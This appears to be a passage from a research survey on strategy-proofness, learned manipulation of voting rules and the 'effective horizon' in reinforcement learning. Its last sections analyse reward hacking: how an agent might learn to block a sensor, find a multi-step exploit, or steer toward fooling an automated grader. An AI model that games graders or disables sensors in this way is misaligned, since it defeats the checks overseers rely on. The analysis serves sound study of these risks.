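Ferraioli and Ventre find a sharp threshold in how many moves agents must plan for a mechanism to perform well on problems where simple greedy methods come within a known factor of the best solution. Suppose each agent has one of ten possible values. A mechanism that repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate keeps that guarantee if agents plan at least three moves. If they plan two or fewer, there are problems on which no mechanism simple enough for them can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. Mechanisms that repeatedly admit the strongest candidate can fail in the same way unless agents plan at least seven moves.

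The two theories disagree about how much planning the clock auction requires. In Pycia and Troyan's theory, one step is enough however many prices the clock runs through, while in Ferraioli and Ventre's, the necessary horizon grows with the number of prices. Which theory suits a particular program presumably depends on whether the program makes a new plan before every move.

### Comparing neighbouring strategies

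An agent might also find her dominant strategy by small steps, without comparing any worst case with any best case. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, formalises this. Zhang describes the paper as preliminary and plans to add an experiment. One specifies which strategies are neighbours, meaning they differ by one small change, such as $1 on a bid or a swap of two adjacent entries in a ranking. Moving to a neighbour is a local improvement if the neighbour is never worse than the current strategy, whatever the others do, and sometimes better. A mechanism is local improvement solvable if an agent who keeps making local improvements always ends at a dominant strategy, wherever she starts and whichever improvements she picks.

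In Zhang's main example, a bidder in a sealed second-price auction values an item at $3.50. She can bid any whole number of dollars up to $7, and nobody wins if the top bids tie. Her dominant bid is $4. To compare $4 with $7 directly, she has to consider three cases, where the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. Neighbouring bids are easier to compare, because b and b + 1 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is b. The lower bid then ties and earns nothing, while the higher bid wins at a price of b and earns 3.50 − b.

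| Change of bid | Only rival bid that matters | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | $0 | $3.50 |
| $1 to $2 | $1 | $2.50 |
| $2 to $3 | $2 | $1.50 |
| $3 to $4 | $3 | $0.50 |
| $5 to $4 | $4 | $0.50 (a loss avoided) |
| $6 to $5 | $5 | $1.50 (a loss avoided) |
| $7 to $6 | $6 | $2.50 (a loss avoided) |

Every bid except $4 has a neighbouring bid that does better, so the bidder can reach $4 from any starting bid. A program that adjusts its bid by a dollar at a time could do the same.

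Strategy-proofness alone doesn't guarantee such a path. Suppose an agent with no opponents chooses 0, 1 or 2 and gets a payoff of 1, 0 or 2 respectively. Choosing 2 is dominant, but if she starts at 0 and looks only at the neighbouring choice, she sees that moving to 1 would lower her payoff, so she stays at 0.

Many familiar mechanisms have the property. Zhang proves that if a mechanism without randomness is strategy-proof for every possible ranking, swapping two adjacent entries can only change which of those two the agent gets. If every such swap changes her outcome in at least one situation, she can correct her ranking one pair at a time until it is honest. This covers top trading cycles and student-proposing deferred acceptance, neither of which is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) in general.

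Zhang uses three games to argue that comparing worst cases with best cases misclassifies some decisions. In the first, two players each pick a number from 0 to K, and each receives her own number plus λ times the other player's number, where λ is greater than K. Take K = 10 and λ = 20. Raising her number by one always gives a player exactly one more, so 10 is plainly her best choice. But 10 is not obviously dominant, because its worst result is 10, when the other player picks 0, while the best result of picking 0 is 200, when the other player picks 10. Zhang proves that no strategy-proof sequential version with the same outcomes is OSP. If λ = 1, there is an OSP version, in which the players take turns raising their numbers by one. Yet picking the highest number is no harder to justify when λ = 20 than when λ = 1.

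Another of the games is Sudoku with a unique solution, which has a payoff of 1 if the solver fills the grid correctly and 0 otherwise. There is no opponent, so the worst result of the correct grid is 1 and the best result of any other grid is 0. Sudoku therefore meets even the strongest standard, SOSP. This remains true if the solver fills in one cell at a time, because a wrong digit guarantees 0 and a correct digit can't lead to anything worse. But Sudoku is not local improvement solvable. If two cells are wrong, correcting only one still leaves a payoff of 0, so the payoffs don't show which cells to change. The remaining game, chess, is similar, because a strategy with two mistakes can be impossible to improve by correcting only one.

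These examples are good evidence that a strategy can be hard to find for reasons unrelated to contingent reasoning or planning. However, the local criterion depends on which strategies count as neighbours, which is partly a modelling choice. If all strategies count as neighbours, every strategy-proof mechanism meets the criterion, including Sudoku.

Even in a clock auction, a learner that compares its strategy only with neighbouring ones can get stuck on a dishonest strategy, depending on how it represents strategies. This can happen if a strategy lists a separate decision for each price and neighbours differ in one of those decisions, but not if a strategy is a single exit price and neighbours differ by one step. Suppose a bidder with a value of $40 plans to leave at $10, but to stay to the end if she is still in at any later price. Changing only the decision at $10 means she could win at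 $60, so it is not an improvement, and changing any later decision has no effect because she has already left.

### Clock auctions in the laboratory

Li tested obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) on three pairs of mechanisms. In theory, both mechanisms in each pair lead to the same outcomes, but only one is OSP. In all three pairs, subjects played their dominant strategies significantly more often in the OSP version, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

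In one pair, four people shared out four goods in random order. Games ended as they would have if everyone had been honest 93 percent of the time when each person picked from the remaining goods at her turn, which is OSP, and 64 percent of the time when the subjects submitted rankings in advance. In his later survey, Li notes that some economists attribute this difference to loss aversion rather than mistakes.

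A clock auction differs from a sealed one in several ways, so its better performance might not be due to obvious strategy-proofness. A 2022 experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, which Zhang discusses, separates these differences. In its "passive clock" treatment, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock determine the result from those bids. They couldn't act while the clock rose, so this treatment was strategically the same as a sealed second-price auction and wasn't obviously strategy-proof. In another treatment, subjects could drop out as the clock rose but couldn't see their rivals do so. In the full clock auction, they could also see their rivals drop out.

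The passive clock removed about half of the difference in deviations from truthful bidding between the sealed auction and the full clock auction. Letting subjects act during the clock, the change that makes honesty obviously dominant, removed a further 12 percent, but this effect was not statistically significant. Seeing rivals drop out accounted for almost 40 percent.

That last effect is puzzling, because a bidder who knows her own value has no use for this information. Neither obvious strategy-proofness nor local improvement explains it, and Zhang attributes it to learning from the environment. Kagel and Levin found a similar effect in auctions of several identical units, where bids were closest to truthful when bidders could see others drop out, even though honesty was not a dominant strategy there.

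Zhang suggests that local comparisons explain the passive clock's success. With a live clock, bidders decide at each price whether to leave now or one step later, so they compare two neighbouring bids. The passive clock requires no such decisions, but it processes the submitted bid one price at a time, which may draw attention to the same comparison. Zhang acknowledges that subjects may instead have learned from watching what happened to their bids, and Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch themselves emphasise learning from feedback. The passive clock's effect lagged about one round behind the live clock's, which fits either explanation. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that obvious strategy-proofness produced most of the clock's advantage, but much less reason to prefer Zhang's account over ordinary learning. Local improvement also can't explain why people in sealed auctions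 tend to bid too much rather than too little.

Evidence from matching is more favourable to obvious strategy-proofness. Bó and Hakimov tested mechanisms in which participants pick one object at a time from a menu but may lose it later and have to pick again. These mechanisms prompt the comparison Zhang has in mind without being OSP. Under top trading cycles, truthful play rose from 35 percent with submitted rankings to 55 percent with picking, or from 56 to 67 percent under a different priority structure. When participants chose in a fixed order of priority, it rose only from 72 to 75 percent, which was not significant, whereas the OSP version reached 98 percent. But participants who picked tentatively got significantly better objects than those who submitted rankings, and did as well as those in the OSP version, so their remaining errors may have been mostly harmless.

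Splitting a decision into many easy steps creates more chances for mistakes. Brown, Stephenson and Velez tested an OSP procedure for rationing a good, which repeatedly asks each participant whether to stop or let her share move by one more unit. Participants chose actions consistent with their dominant strategy more often than when they reported the amount they wanted, but the procedure reached the intended outcome no more often. The experimenters attribute this to mistakes that accumulate over several moves. Someone with a 95 percent chance of choosing correctly at each of ten independent steps has only about a 60 percent chance of making no mistakes.

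## What trial and error can find

Definitions of obviousness describe agents who think about a mechanism before they use it. A learned agent uses the mechanism many times and adjusts to the results, so the manipulations it finds depend on how often each situation comes up, which the definitions don't take into account.

Suppose two towns assign students to schools by the same rules, but the popular schools fill up in the first round almost every year in one town and only once a decade in the other. Given enough years, the parents in Troyan and Morrill's account would record the same possible outcomes in both towns, and the same misreports would be obvious to them. A learner would come to behave differently in the two towns, because the usual training methods favour whatever earns more on average. The same possible outcomes can produce different averages, so whether a manipulation is obvious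 doesn't determine whether it is worth learning.

A learner won't discover an obvious manipulation if the situations where it helps never occur in training. The student described earlier can guarantee herself Birch, her second choice, by ranking it first under the Boston mechanism. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 to her. If an honest list gets her Ash in a fraction x of years, Cedar in a fraction y, and Birch otherwise, it is worth 0.6 + 0.4x − 0.6y on average, while the lie is worth 0.6. The lie does better only if y is more than two thirds of x. If no other student ever ranks Birch first, y is zero, and a learner that tries both lists will settle on the honest one. The lie is still an obvious manipulation in Troyan and Morrill's sense, because the rules allow a year in which the honest list gets her Cedar.

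For a program that learns by trial and error, expected values are easier to compare than best and worst cases. The program can keep an average as a single number and update it after each round. If the worst case occurs once in a thousand rounds, the program has to play about a thousand rounds to encounter it, and even then it can't tell whether something worse is possible. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* argues that comparing best and worst cases takes less cognitive effort than comparing expected values, which is plausible for a person who is reading the rules.

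### What a small gain costs in samples

Learning a manipulation that isn't obvious can take a great many rounds. In the earlier Borda example, burying the main rival gains the voter 0.2 against one combination of the other four ballots and loses her 0.6 against another. Let the favourable combination occur in a fraction p of elections and the unfavourable one in a fraction q, and assume that the two ballots do equally well in all other elections. The lie then gains 0.2p − 0.6q on average. At frequencies of 5 percent and 1 percent,

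mean gain = 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.004

The mean gain is tiny compared with the ordinary variation from one election to the next. The standard error of an average over n elections is the square root of (variance / n). A reasonable target is enough elections for the mean gain to equal two standard errors. A learner that prefers the ballot with the higher average so far then picks the right one about 98 percent of the time.

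How many elections this takes depends on the feedback. Suppose first that the learner sees after each election what the honest ballot would have brought (counting a tie at its average value). It can then record the gain from lying directly, and that gain is 0.2, −0.6 or, most often, 0:

variance = 0.05 × 0.2² + 0.01 × 0.6² − 0.004² ≈ 0.0056

n = 4 × 0.0056 / 0.004² ≈ 1,400 elections

If the learner sees only its own result, it has to try the two ballots in separate elections and compare the averages. All the variation in who wins now gets in the way. If a wins 40 percent of elections, b 35 percent and c 25 percent, the voter's utility has a variance of about 0.15. The difference between two averages of n elections each then has a variance of 2 × 0.15 / n, so

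n = 4 × 2 × 0.15 / 0.004² = 75,000 elections for each ballot

Rarer opportunities widen the gap. If both combinations were ten times less frequent, the first kind of learner would need 14,000 elections and the second 7.5 million for each ballot. The bidders that Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated played a million auctions per run. That would be plenty for the second kind of learner to find the original lie, but far too few for it to find the rarer version.

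This kind of agent can therefore learn a non-obvious manipulation, but it needs many samples because the average gain is small relative to the noise. An obvious manipulation with the same average gain of 0.004 and the same noise would take just as many. By contrast, when the other voters choose their ballots uniformly at random, the same Borda lie loses about 0.09 on average, and a learner that sees only its own results could discover this after roughly 150 elections with each ballot.

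Some learners can't rank the ballots reliably however long they train. A Q-learner that always gives new experience the same weight α gradually forgets old results, so its estimates stay about as noisy as an average over (2 − α)/α rounds. With α = 0.05, that is 39 rounds, and the learner would rank the two ballots correctly only about 52 percent of the time, even if it kept trying both equally often forever. To match an average over 75,000 elections, it would need an α of about 0.00003.

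The voter can learn the same lie much faster if a poll shows her when the favourable combination has come up. In those elections the honest ballot leads to a draw between a and b, worth 1 or 0.6 to her, while the false ballot always brings 1. A handful of such elections is enough to show the difference, and because they make up 5 percent of all elections, she will see that many within about a hundred. She can also learn to lie only in those elections, which raises her average gain from 0.004 to 0.01.

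### Climbing towards an honest report

In a strategy-proof mechanism there is no profitable lie to find, and the designer hopes that a learner will end up at the truth from wherever it starts. Zhang's idea of local improvement, a change to a neighbouring strategy that is never worse and sometimes better, was meant for people who reason about the rules, but it has a consequence for programs that climb by small steps. Write μ(r) for the probability that the rivals behave in the way r. If a learner moves from strategy s to its neighbour s′, its average payoff changes by

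Σ over r of μ(r) [u(s′, r) − u(s, r)]

If s′ is a local improvement, none of the bracketed differences is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive whenever every r has a positive probability. Zhang proves that in a local improvement solvable mechanism, every strategy that is not dominant has an improving neighbour, so no such strategy is a local maximum of the average payoff. A hill-climber that keeps moving to a neighbour with a higher average can therefore stop only at a dominant strategy. If truth-telling is the only dominant strategy, the hill-climber cannot stop at a dishonest one.

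This is an inference from Zhang's definition, not a result in the paper. It assumes that the learner measures averages accurately and that its rivals' behaviour doesn't change while it climbs. The learner need not follow Zhang's path. It may also make moves that improve its average outcome but sometimes leave it worse off, and it will still reach the end point, because its average rises at every step and the number of strategies is finite.

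In Zhang's sealed second-price auction, a bidder with a value of $3.50 who moves from $3 to $4 gains, on average, $0.50 times the probability that the highest rival bid is exactly $3. If that probability is 1 percent, the gain is half a cent. A bidder who learns the highest rival bid after each round can detect this effect much more easily than that of the Borda lie. The Borda lie helps in some cases and hurts in others, and these largely cancel out, whereas $4 does better than $3 in every auction where the two bids lead to different outcomes. The bidder needs to see only one such auction, which takes about a hundred rounds on average. This shortcut is not available to a bidder who sees only its own payoff.

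The argument fails when some rival behaviour never occurs. Suppose the highest rival bid is $0 in half the auctions and $3 in the other half. A bidder with a value of $3.50 who starts at $1 wins only against $0 and makes $1.75 on average. Bids of $2 and $3 earn the same, because no rival ever bids $1 or $2 and a bid of $3 only ties with $3. A bid of $4 would average $2.00, but a hill-climber that moves only when its average rises stays at $1.

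Rankings can go wrong in the same way, with a larger loss. Suppose students take turns choosing from the remaining school places, using lists submitted in advance. One student prefers Ash to Birch and Birch to Cedar, but currently submits the reverse order. By her turn Birch is always full, while Ash and Cedar always have places, so she goes to Cedar every year. Swapping either the first two or the last two entries on her list still gets her Cedar. Lifting Ash above Cedar takes two adjacent swaps, and after the first she still goes to Cedar.

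Zhang excludes such cases by requiring every swap to matter in at least one situation. The situation only has to be possible for someone who reasons from the rules, but a learner has to encounter it in training often enough for it to stand out from the noise.

Many learners aren't confined to small steps. A learner that sometimes picks at random from all the strategies can't get trapped in this way, and it would find Ash. But its search takes longer as the number of schools grows, because there are 6 ways to rank three schools and 720 ways to rank six.

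### Networks trained to manipulate elections

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) trained over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to cast a single strategic ballot in elections where everyone else votes sincerely. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, and each used one of eight voting methods that are not strategy-proof.

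Each network received the manipulating voter's utility for every candidate, together with one of six kinds of information about the election:

- the number of first-place votes for each candidate
- the order of the candidates by first-place votes
- the margin by which each candidate beats or loses to each other candidate
- the same margins, replaced by their order of size
- only who beats whom (the "majority matrix")
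- who would win if everyone voted sincerely

None of these reveals the other ballots in full. The network's output was a probability for every possible ranking of the candidates.

The training used labelled examples. For each simulated election, the researchers found which of the manipulator's possible ballots would give her the highest expected utility, given the votes the others had cast, and labelled those ballots correct. They then trained the network to put its probability on the correct ballots. Training ran for an average of about 600 steps of 512 elections each, or about 300,000 labelled elections, counting any repeats.

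The researchers scored a trained network on the ballot it gave the highest probability. The score is the utility the voter gained from that ballot compared with a sincere one, divided by the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. A score of zero means that the network did as well as a sincere ballot, and a negative score means that it did worse. The benchmark was an ideal manipulator, who sees every other ballot and always submits a best response.

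| Method | How it picks a winner | What the networks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first-place votes | High profits; the order of the candidates by first-place votes was enough |
| Borda | Adds up points for places on the ballots | High profits even from the majority matrix, and with small networks |
| Black's | Elects the candidate who beats all others head to head, or the Borda winner if there is none | Vulnerable, apparently because it falls back on Borda |
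| Instant Runoff | Repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first-place votes | Low profits, though 30–40 percent of the ideal manipulator's when the network was given the sincere winners |
| Minimax | Elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest | Low profits; negative or barely positive from the sincere winners alone |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the narrowest defeat in each cycle of head-to-head results, then elects whoever is undefeated | Much the same as Minimax |
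| Nanson | Repeatedly drops candidates with below-average Borda scores | Profits under two of the three models of voters' preferences |
| Stable Voting | Narrows down the Split Cycle winners | Almost no profit with 11 voters and more with 10; needed larger networks than Borda |

Profits also depended on how the researchers generated preferences. They were highest when each voter's utility for each candidate was random, lower in a model that generates rankings with some agreement between voters, and lowest when voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates. In the first two models, large enough networks that saw only the majority matrix made a profit against all eight methods. In the spatial model, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. First-place counts were of little use in elections with six candidates,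 except against Plurality.

The ideal manipulator could gain more when there were more candidates, which fits a 1985 result by Nitzan, cited by Aziz and Lam, that manipulation of point-scoring rules succeeds more often with more candidates and fewer voters. The networks' profits stopped rising at four or five candidates under most methods, and their share of the ideal profit fell as the number of candidates increased from three to six.

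### Why Borda is easier to learn than Instant Runoff

An ideal manipulator does well against both Borda and Instant Runoff, and better against Instant Runoff than against several other methods. Networks with limited information did well only against Borda, probably because the methods differ in how much a voter needs to know before lying is worth the risk.

A candidate's Borda score is the number of times that some voter ranks her above some rival. With n voters and m candidates, it equals (n(m − 1) + S)/2, where S is the sum of her margins over her rivals. A rival loses one point for each place that a voter lowers her, so with six candidates, moving her from second place to last takes away four points. A network can therefore manipulate Borda fairly well with a rule of thumb such as "put the strongest rival last", and even the majority matrix gives a good idea of who is strong. Networks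 gained still more from lying when they had the exact margins. Borda and Black's were the only methods for which the full margins were substantially more useful than the majority matrix.

Under Instant Runoff, the same kind of voter can gain by helping a candidate she dislikes. Suppose 14 people vote. Six of them, including the manipulator, prefer a > b > c, four vote b > a > c, and four vote c > b > a. If she votes honestly, b and c tie for the fewest first-place votes. If b drops out, a beats c by 10 to 4, and if c drops out, b beats a by 8 to 6, so a and b are equally likely to win. If she ranks c first instead, b alone has the fewest first-place votes and drops out, and a wins for certain.

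She can know that this will work only if she knows that b and c are tied and where the eliminated candidate's votes will go. In a slightly different election, the lie backfires. Suppose honest ballots give a and b five first-place votes each and c four, and c's supporters prefer a to b. If she votes honestly, a wins. If she lies, a has the fewest first-place votes and b wins.

Neither first-place counts nor margins are enough to tell such elections apart. First-place counts show who is tied, but not where votes will transfer. Margins don't determine first-place counts, because two voters with exactly opposite rankings cancel out in every head-to-head comparison. Replacing such a pair with another opposite pair leaves all the margins unchanged but can change who drops out first. Each network in the experiment got only one of the two.

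The ideal manipulator can limit its lies to elections where lying helps, but a network must submit the same ballot in every election that gives it the same input. Its gain from lying is therefore the average over those elections. Under Borda that average is often clearly positive, while under Instant Runoff the gains and losses seem largely to cancel out.

This explanation fits the result for sincere winners less well. Networks that saw only the sincere winner or winners still earned 30 to 40 percent of the ideal profit against Instant Runoff. A list with two winners reveals a tie, which is useful because a single voter matters only in very close elections. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the list also reveals ties under Minimax, where it was nearly useless.

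Minimax and Split Cycle were hard to manipulate for a different reason, presumably the difficulty of the calculation or the rarity of opportunities rather than a lack of information. Every method in the study except Plurality and Instant Runoff chooses its winners from the margins alone, so a voter who knows the margins and her own sincere ballot could work out the effect of any lie, as the ideal manipulator does. Yet the networks did little better with the margins than with the majority matrix.

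Computational difficulty might protect a voting rule from manipulation. Under Nanson, deciding whether a voter can get a chosen candidate elected is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The networks in the study learned to manipulate Nanson, but the hardness result didn't apply at this scale because six candidates allow only 720 ballots to check.

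### The same rules, judged by obviousness

Aziz and Lam's results imply that none of the eight methods is obviously manipulable. Those results assume a fixed order for breaking ties, whereas the experiment used lotteries. The conclusion still holds because the other voters, of whom there are at least four, can make any candidate win without a tie, whatever ballot the manipulator submits. They can do this by ranking that candidate first and spreading their lower places evenly.

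Borda and Minimax are both classified as "not obviously manipulable", even though small networks learned to exploit Borda and the best networks in the spatial model could not exploit Minimax at all. This is consistent with the definition, which concerns a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots. But a designer can infer almost nothing from the classification about how a voting rule will hold up against trained agents with some polling data.

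In other theories too, whether a rule can be manipulated depends on how much the voter knows. Aziz and Lam describe work by Conitzer and colleagues on "dominating" manipulations, which are never worse for the voter than telling the truth, given what the voter knows. When the voter has no information, there are no dominating manipulations under Borda or under rules that always elect a candidate who beats everyone head to head. Even this standard is stricter than a learner's, since a learner will accept a lie that often hurts as long as it helps on average.

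### Labels and rewards

Learning to manipulate is much easier from supervised labels than from rewards alone. To label the best ballots, Holliday and colleagues had to know how everyone else had voted, which the manipulator doesn't know. A network trained on rewards would submit one ballot per election and receive only the winner as feedback. The Borda lie required 75,000 elections per ballot, so testing each of 720 ballots separately at that rate would take 54 million elections. A neural network would probably need fewer because it can generalise between similar ballots, but without labels it would still have to find the best ones by experiment.

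The figure of 75,000 comes from an invented example, but its scale looks realistic. The researchers tested each network on about 36,000 elections on average to bring the standard error of its profit below 0.0005. That implies a variance of about 0.009 in the gain from a single ballot, not far from the 0.0056 in the Borda calculation. They could measure gains this precisely because they computed what the sincere ballot would have yielded in the same election.

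Labels also have a drawback, because they record which ballots are best but not by how much. Suppose that in the Borda example the lie gains 0.2 in 5 percent of elections, loses 0.6 in 2 percent, and does as well as the truth in the rest. The lie loses 0.002 on average, so a learner trained on payoffs would eventually stop using it. If a network trained on labels could not tell these elections apart, it would choose the lie, because the lie is the uniquely best ballot more often than the truth is. This may explain some of the negative scores in the experiment, since a network can always score zero by voting sincerely. The labelled results are therefore not an upper limit on what reward training could achieve, even though training on labels is a much easier way to start.

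Classification by labels also becomes infeasible beyond six candidates, so Holliday and colleagues plan a version that uses reinforcement learning. Others have started using learned manipulators to design voting rules. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) trains a network to choose the winner and tests it against a second network that votes strategically. Language models might avoid most of the sampling, because they can reason about a described election without having played thousands of others. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets up a benchmark to test whether a model that reads the votes in plain language can find a ballot that improves its result, and which voting rules make this easiest.

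## How far ahead a reinforcement learner has to look

Unlike casting a ballot, many reward hacks take a series of actions. For example, the boat in CoastRunners had to leave the course, find the lagoon and keep turning. An agent with A possible actions at each of T steps has Aᵀ possible sequences, which is 1,024 for two actions and ten steps, and about 7 × 10²³ for three actions and 50 steps. In the worst case, only one sequence earns any reward, and a learner has to try about half of the sequences to have an even chance of finding it.

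Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, often succeeds on tasks where exhaustive search would be hopeless, even though it explores largely at random. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) propose that this is because, in many tasks, a learner can tell whether a move is good by repeatedly making it, playing at random afterwards and averaging the results. Their "effective horizon" measures how much exhaustive search a task needs before this method works.

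### Search a little, then play at random

The definition rests on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). To choose its first action, GORP does the following:

1. It lists every possible sequence of the next k actions, of which there are Aᵏ.
2. It plays each sequence m times, finishing every episode with random actions.
3. It averages the total reward over the m episodes for each sequence.
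4. It takes the sequence with the highest average and keeps only the first action.

It then replays that action, runs the same search from the second step, and continues until it has fixed an action for every step.

Each search takes Aᵏ × m episodes of T steps, and there are T searches, so the total number of steps played is

T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × A^(k + log_A m)

The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The algorithm therefore needs T² × Aᴴ steps, whereas the exponent in the worst case is T. With two actions, doubling the number of random continuations increases the number of steps as much as searching one step further.

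If random play ranks the moves in the wrong order, k has to rise, because more continuations can't correct the ranking. If it ranks them correctly but by a small margin, m has to rise roughly with the inverse square of that margin, as in the Borda calculation.

Laidlaw and colleagues work through three simple cases. If a single sequence gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0, random play ranks the correct first move highest on average, but it finds that sequence so rarely that H is about as long as the task. If every correct action gives a reward of 1, a few random continuations are enough to identify the correct moves, and H hardly depends on T. If the task gives those same rewards only at the end, H stays just as short, because the random continuations run to the end and so include those rewards.

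Sudoku, one of Zhang's examples, belongs with the first case. A learner that knew the exact average success rate of random completions after each possible digit could solve the puzzle one digit at a time, because only correct digits leave any chance of success. But with 50 cells to fill, only about one random completion in 5 × 10⁴⁷ is correct.

### Tests on 155 environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks (67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 small grid worlds), some of which they shortened. For each environment, they listed every state and transition, in some cases tens of millions of states, and calculated the effective horizon. They then ran two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps. PPO trains a policy by gradient steps, and DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

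In 104 of the environments, an agent could play optimally by always taking the action with the highest average return under random play. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those (77 percent), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29 percent).

The table compares the effective horizon with two other measures. The planning window, an older measure, is the number of steps of reward the learner must consider, with everything later left out. "Correlation" is the rank correlation between predicted and actual training time in cases where the algorithm succeeded, and "accuracy" is how often the measure correctly predicted whether the algorithm would succeed.

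| Measure | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |

The correlations are impressive, given that PPO's training times correlate with DQN's at only 0.77. The accuracy figures are less impressive, because always predicting success would be right 61 percent of the time for PPO, which solved 95 of the environments, and 75 percent of the time for DQN, which solved 117. The researchers also chose the cut-off for each measure that best fitted the results. For DQN, the effective horizon does only slightly better than the planning window.

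The measure predicts actual training time only roughly. For half the environments where PPO succeeded, the predicted number of steps was off by a factor of more than 31. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, for example, H is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million training steps, far below the worst-case bound of about 10²⁵. Both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

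The measure did less well at predicting how adding intermediate rewards changes training time. Across 77 modified grid worlds, its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual change for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window's predictions for DQN had a correlation of 0.70.

### Environments with chance in them

GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which works poorly when the same action can lead to different states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces GORP's averages with a neural network. Its algorithm, SQIRL, plays many episodes at random and trains the network to predict the total reward that follows each action in each state if play continues at random. It then looks k − 1 steps further by repeatedly updating these predictions to assume the best next action instead of a random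 one, much as a Q-learner does. The stochastic effective horizon is k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and the next best, with total reward scaled from 0 to 1.

SQIRL was tested on versions of the 155 environments in which each step had a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting on the random-play averages alone achieved at least 95 percent of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85 percent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

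SQIRL, which looks at most five steps ahead (the largest k that Laidlaw and colleagues tried), can do much of what standard algorithms do. But they searched for the best k and m in each environment and tuned PPO and DQN only slightly, which favors SQIRL in the comparison. Even so, PPO solved at least 27 environments that SQIRL didn't, so PPO must sometimes do more than a shallow search.

### Later work on random play as a guide

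These two papers introduced the effective horizon and share a set of test environments. Several later studies examine related claims, but not the effective horizon itself.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the action with the highest average reward when all later actions are random is always optimal if actions have no random effects, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and the only reward is a pass or fail at the end. A language model that writes out a solution to a maths problem for automatic marking meets all three conditions. The average is then the probability that a random continuation passes. It is zero only when no continuation can pass, so an agent that keeps choosing the action with the highest average never enters a dead end.

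A grader that has been fooled passes a wrong solution just as it would a correct one. An agent following the rule starts down the branch where random continuations pass more often. The theorem therefore implies, although the paper doesn't discuss it, that the agent will start toward fooling the grader if random continuations are more likely to do that than to solve the problem.

Other results are less favourable to random play as a measure of difficulty. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested two measures based on neural networks with random weights. One rated a two-joint robot arm as easier to control than a one-joint arm, and the other rated tasks that reward only success as easier than tasks that reward progress. Robotics and ordinary training experience suggest the reverse in both cases. However, using a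 network with random weights differs from choosing each action at random, because the network may repeat one action throughout an episode.

Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, found that measures calculated from a complete table of states do not, on their own, predict well how hard a task is for deep reinforcement learning. The same task can be much harder when the agent's input is pixels rather than a short list of numbers. Their criticism probably applies to the effective horizon too, because it is calculated from the same kind of table. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the effective horizon leaves out generalisation from one state to similar ones.

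### A blocked sensor and a ten-move exploit

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. In a ten-step task with two actions per step, an agent can spend its first step blocking a sensor, which costs 0.1, or start on the intended work. After blocking, half of all random continuations pay 2, and without blocking, half pay 1. For simplicity, the last move alone decides whether a continuation pays. The averages are

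blocking: ½ × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9

working: ½ × 1 = 0.5

Blocking ranks first even when later moves are random, so one step of search is enough. With a single continuation for each first move, blocking comes out ahead half the time, which just meets the definition, so H = 1. With 31 continuations each, it comes out ahead about 98 percent of the time. These results assume that training credits the first move with the later reward. Some training methods deliberately don't, and under those the agent would register only the 0.1 loss.

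Now replace the sensor with an exploit that pays 3 if the agent makes the right first move and then nine further exact moves, and otherwise pays nothing. Its average under random play is 3/2⁹, or about 0.006, against 0.5 for the intended work. GORP with one step of search chooses the work, and additional continuations only confirm that choice, because 0.006 is the correct average. To have an even chance of finding the exploit, GORP must try every sequence of nine moves and leave only the last to chance, so H = 9. The formula gives 200 steps of play for the sensor and 51,200 for the exploit. (In a task this short, it would be cheaper to try all 1,024 sequences once, which takes 10,240 steps.)

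The exploit is hard to find because a partly completed attempt earns nothing, not because it takes ten moves. Suppose instead that each correct move added 0.3 to a reward given at the end, provided the first move was correct. The complete exploit would still take ten moves and earn 3, all of it at the end. But with random play afterward, a correct first move would earn an average of 0.3 + 9 × 0.15 = 1.65, well above 0.5, and each later correct move would raise the average by 0.3 compared with the wrong one. One step of search would find the whole plan, and about 16 continuations per action would be enough to get each move right about 98 percent of the time.

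A search with limited lookahead can therefore still find a long plan. Designers often reward partial progress to make a task learnable, and if the steps toward a hack also earn those rewards, the hack becomes easier to learn too.

A long effective horizon also doesn't protect against simple hacks, because H concerns only the policy with the highest reward. If one task contained both the sensor and the original ten-move exploit, the exploit would make H long, but a learner could still discover the sensor within a few dozen episodes.

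### Moving income between tax years

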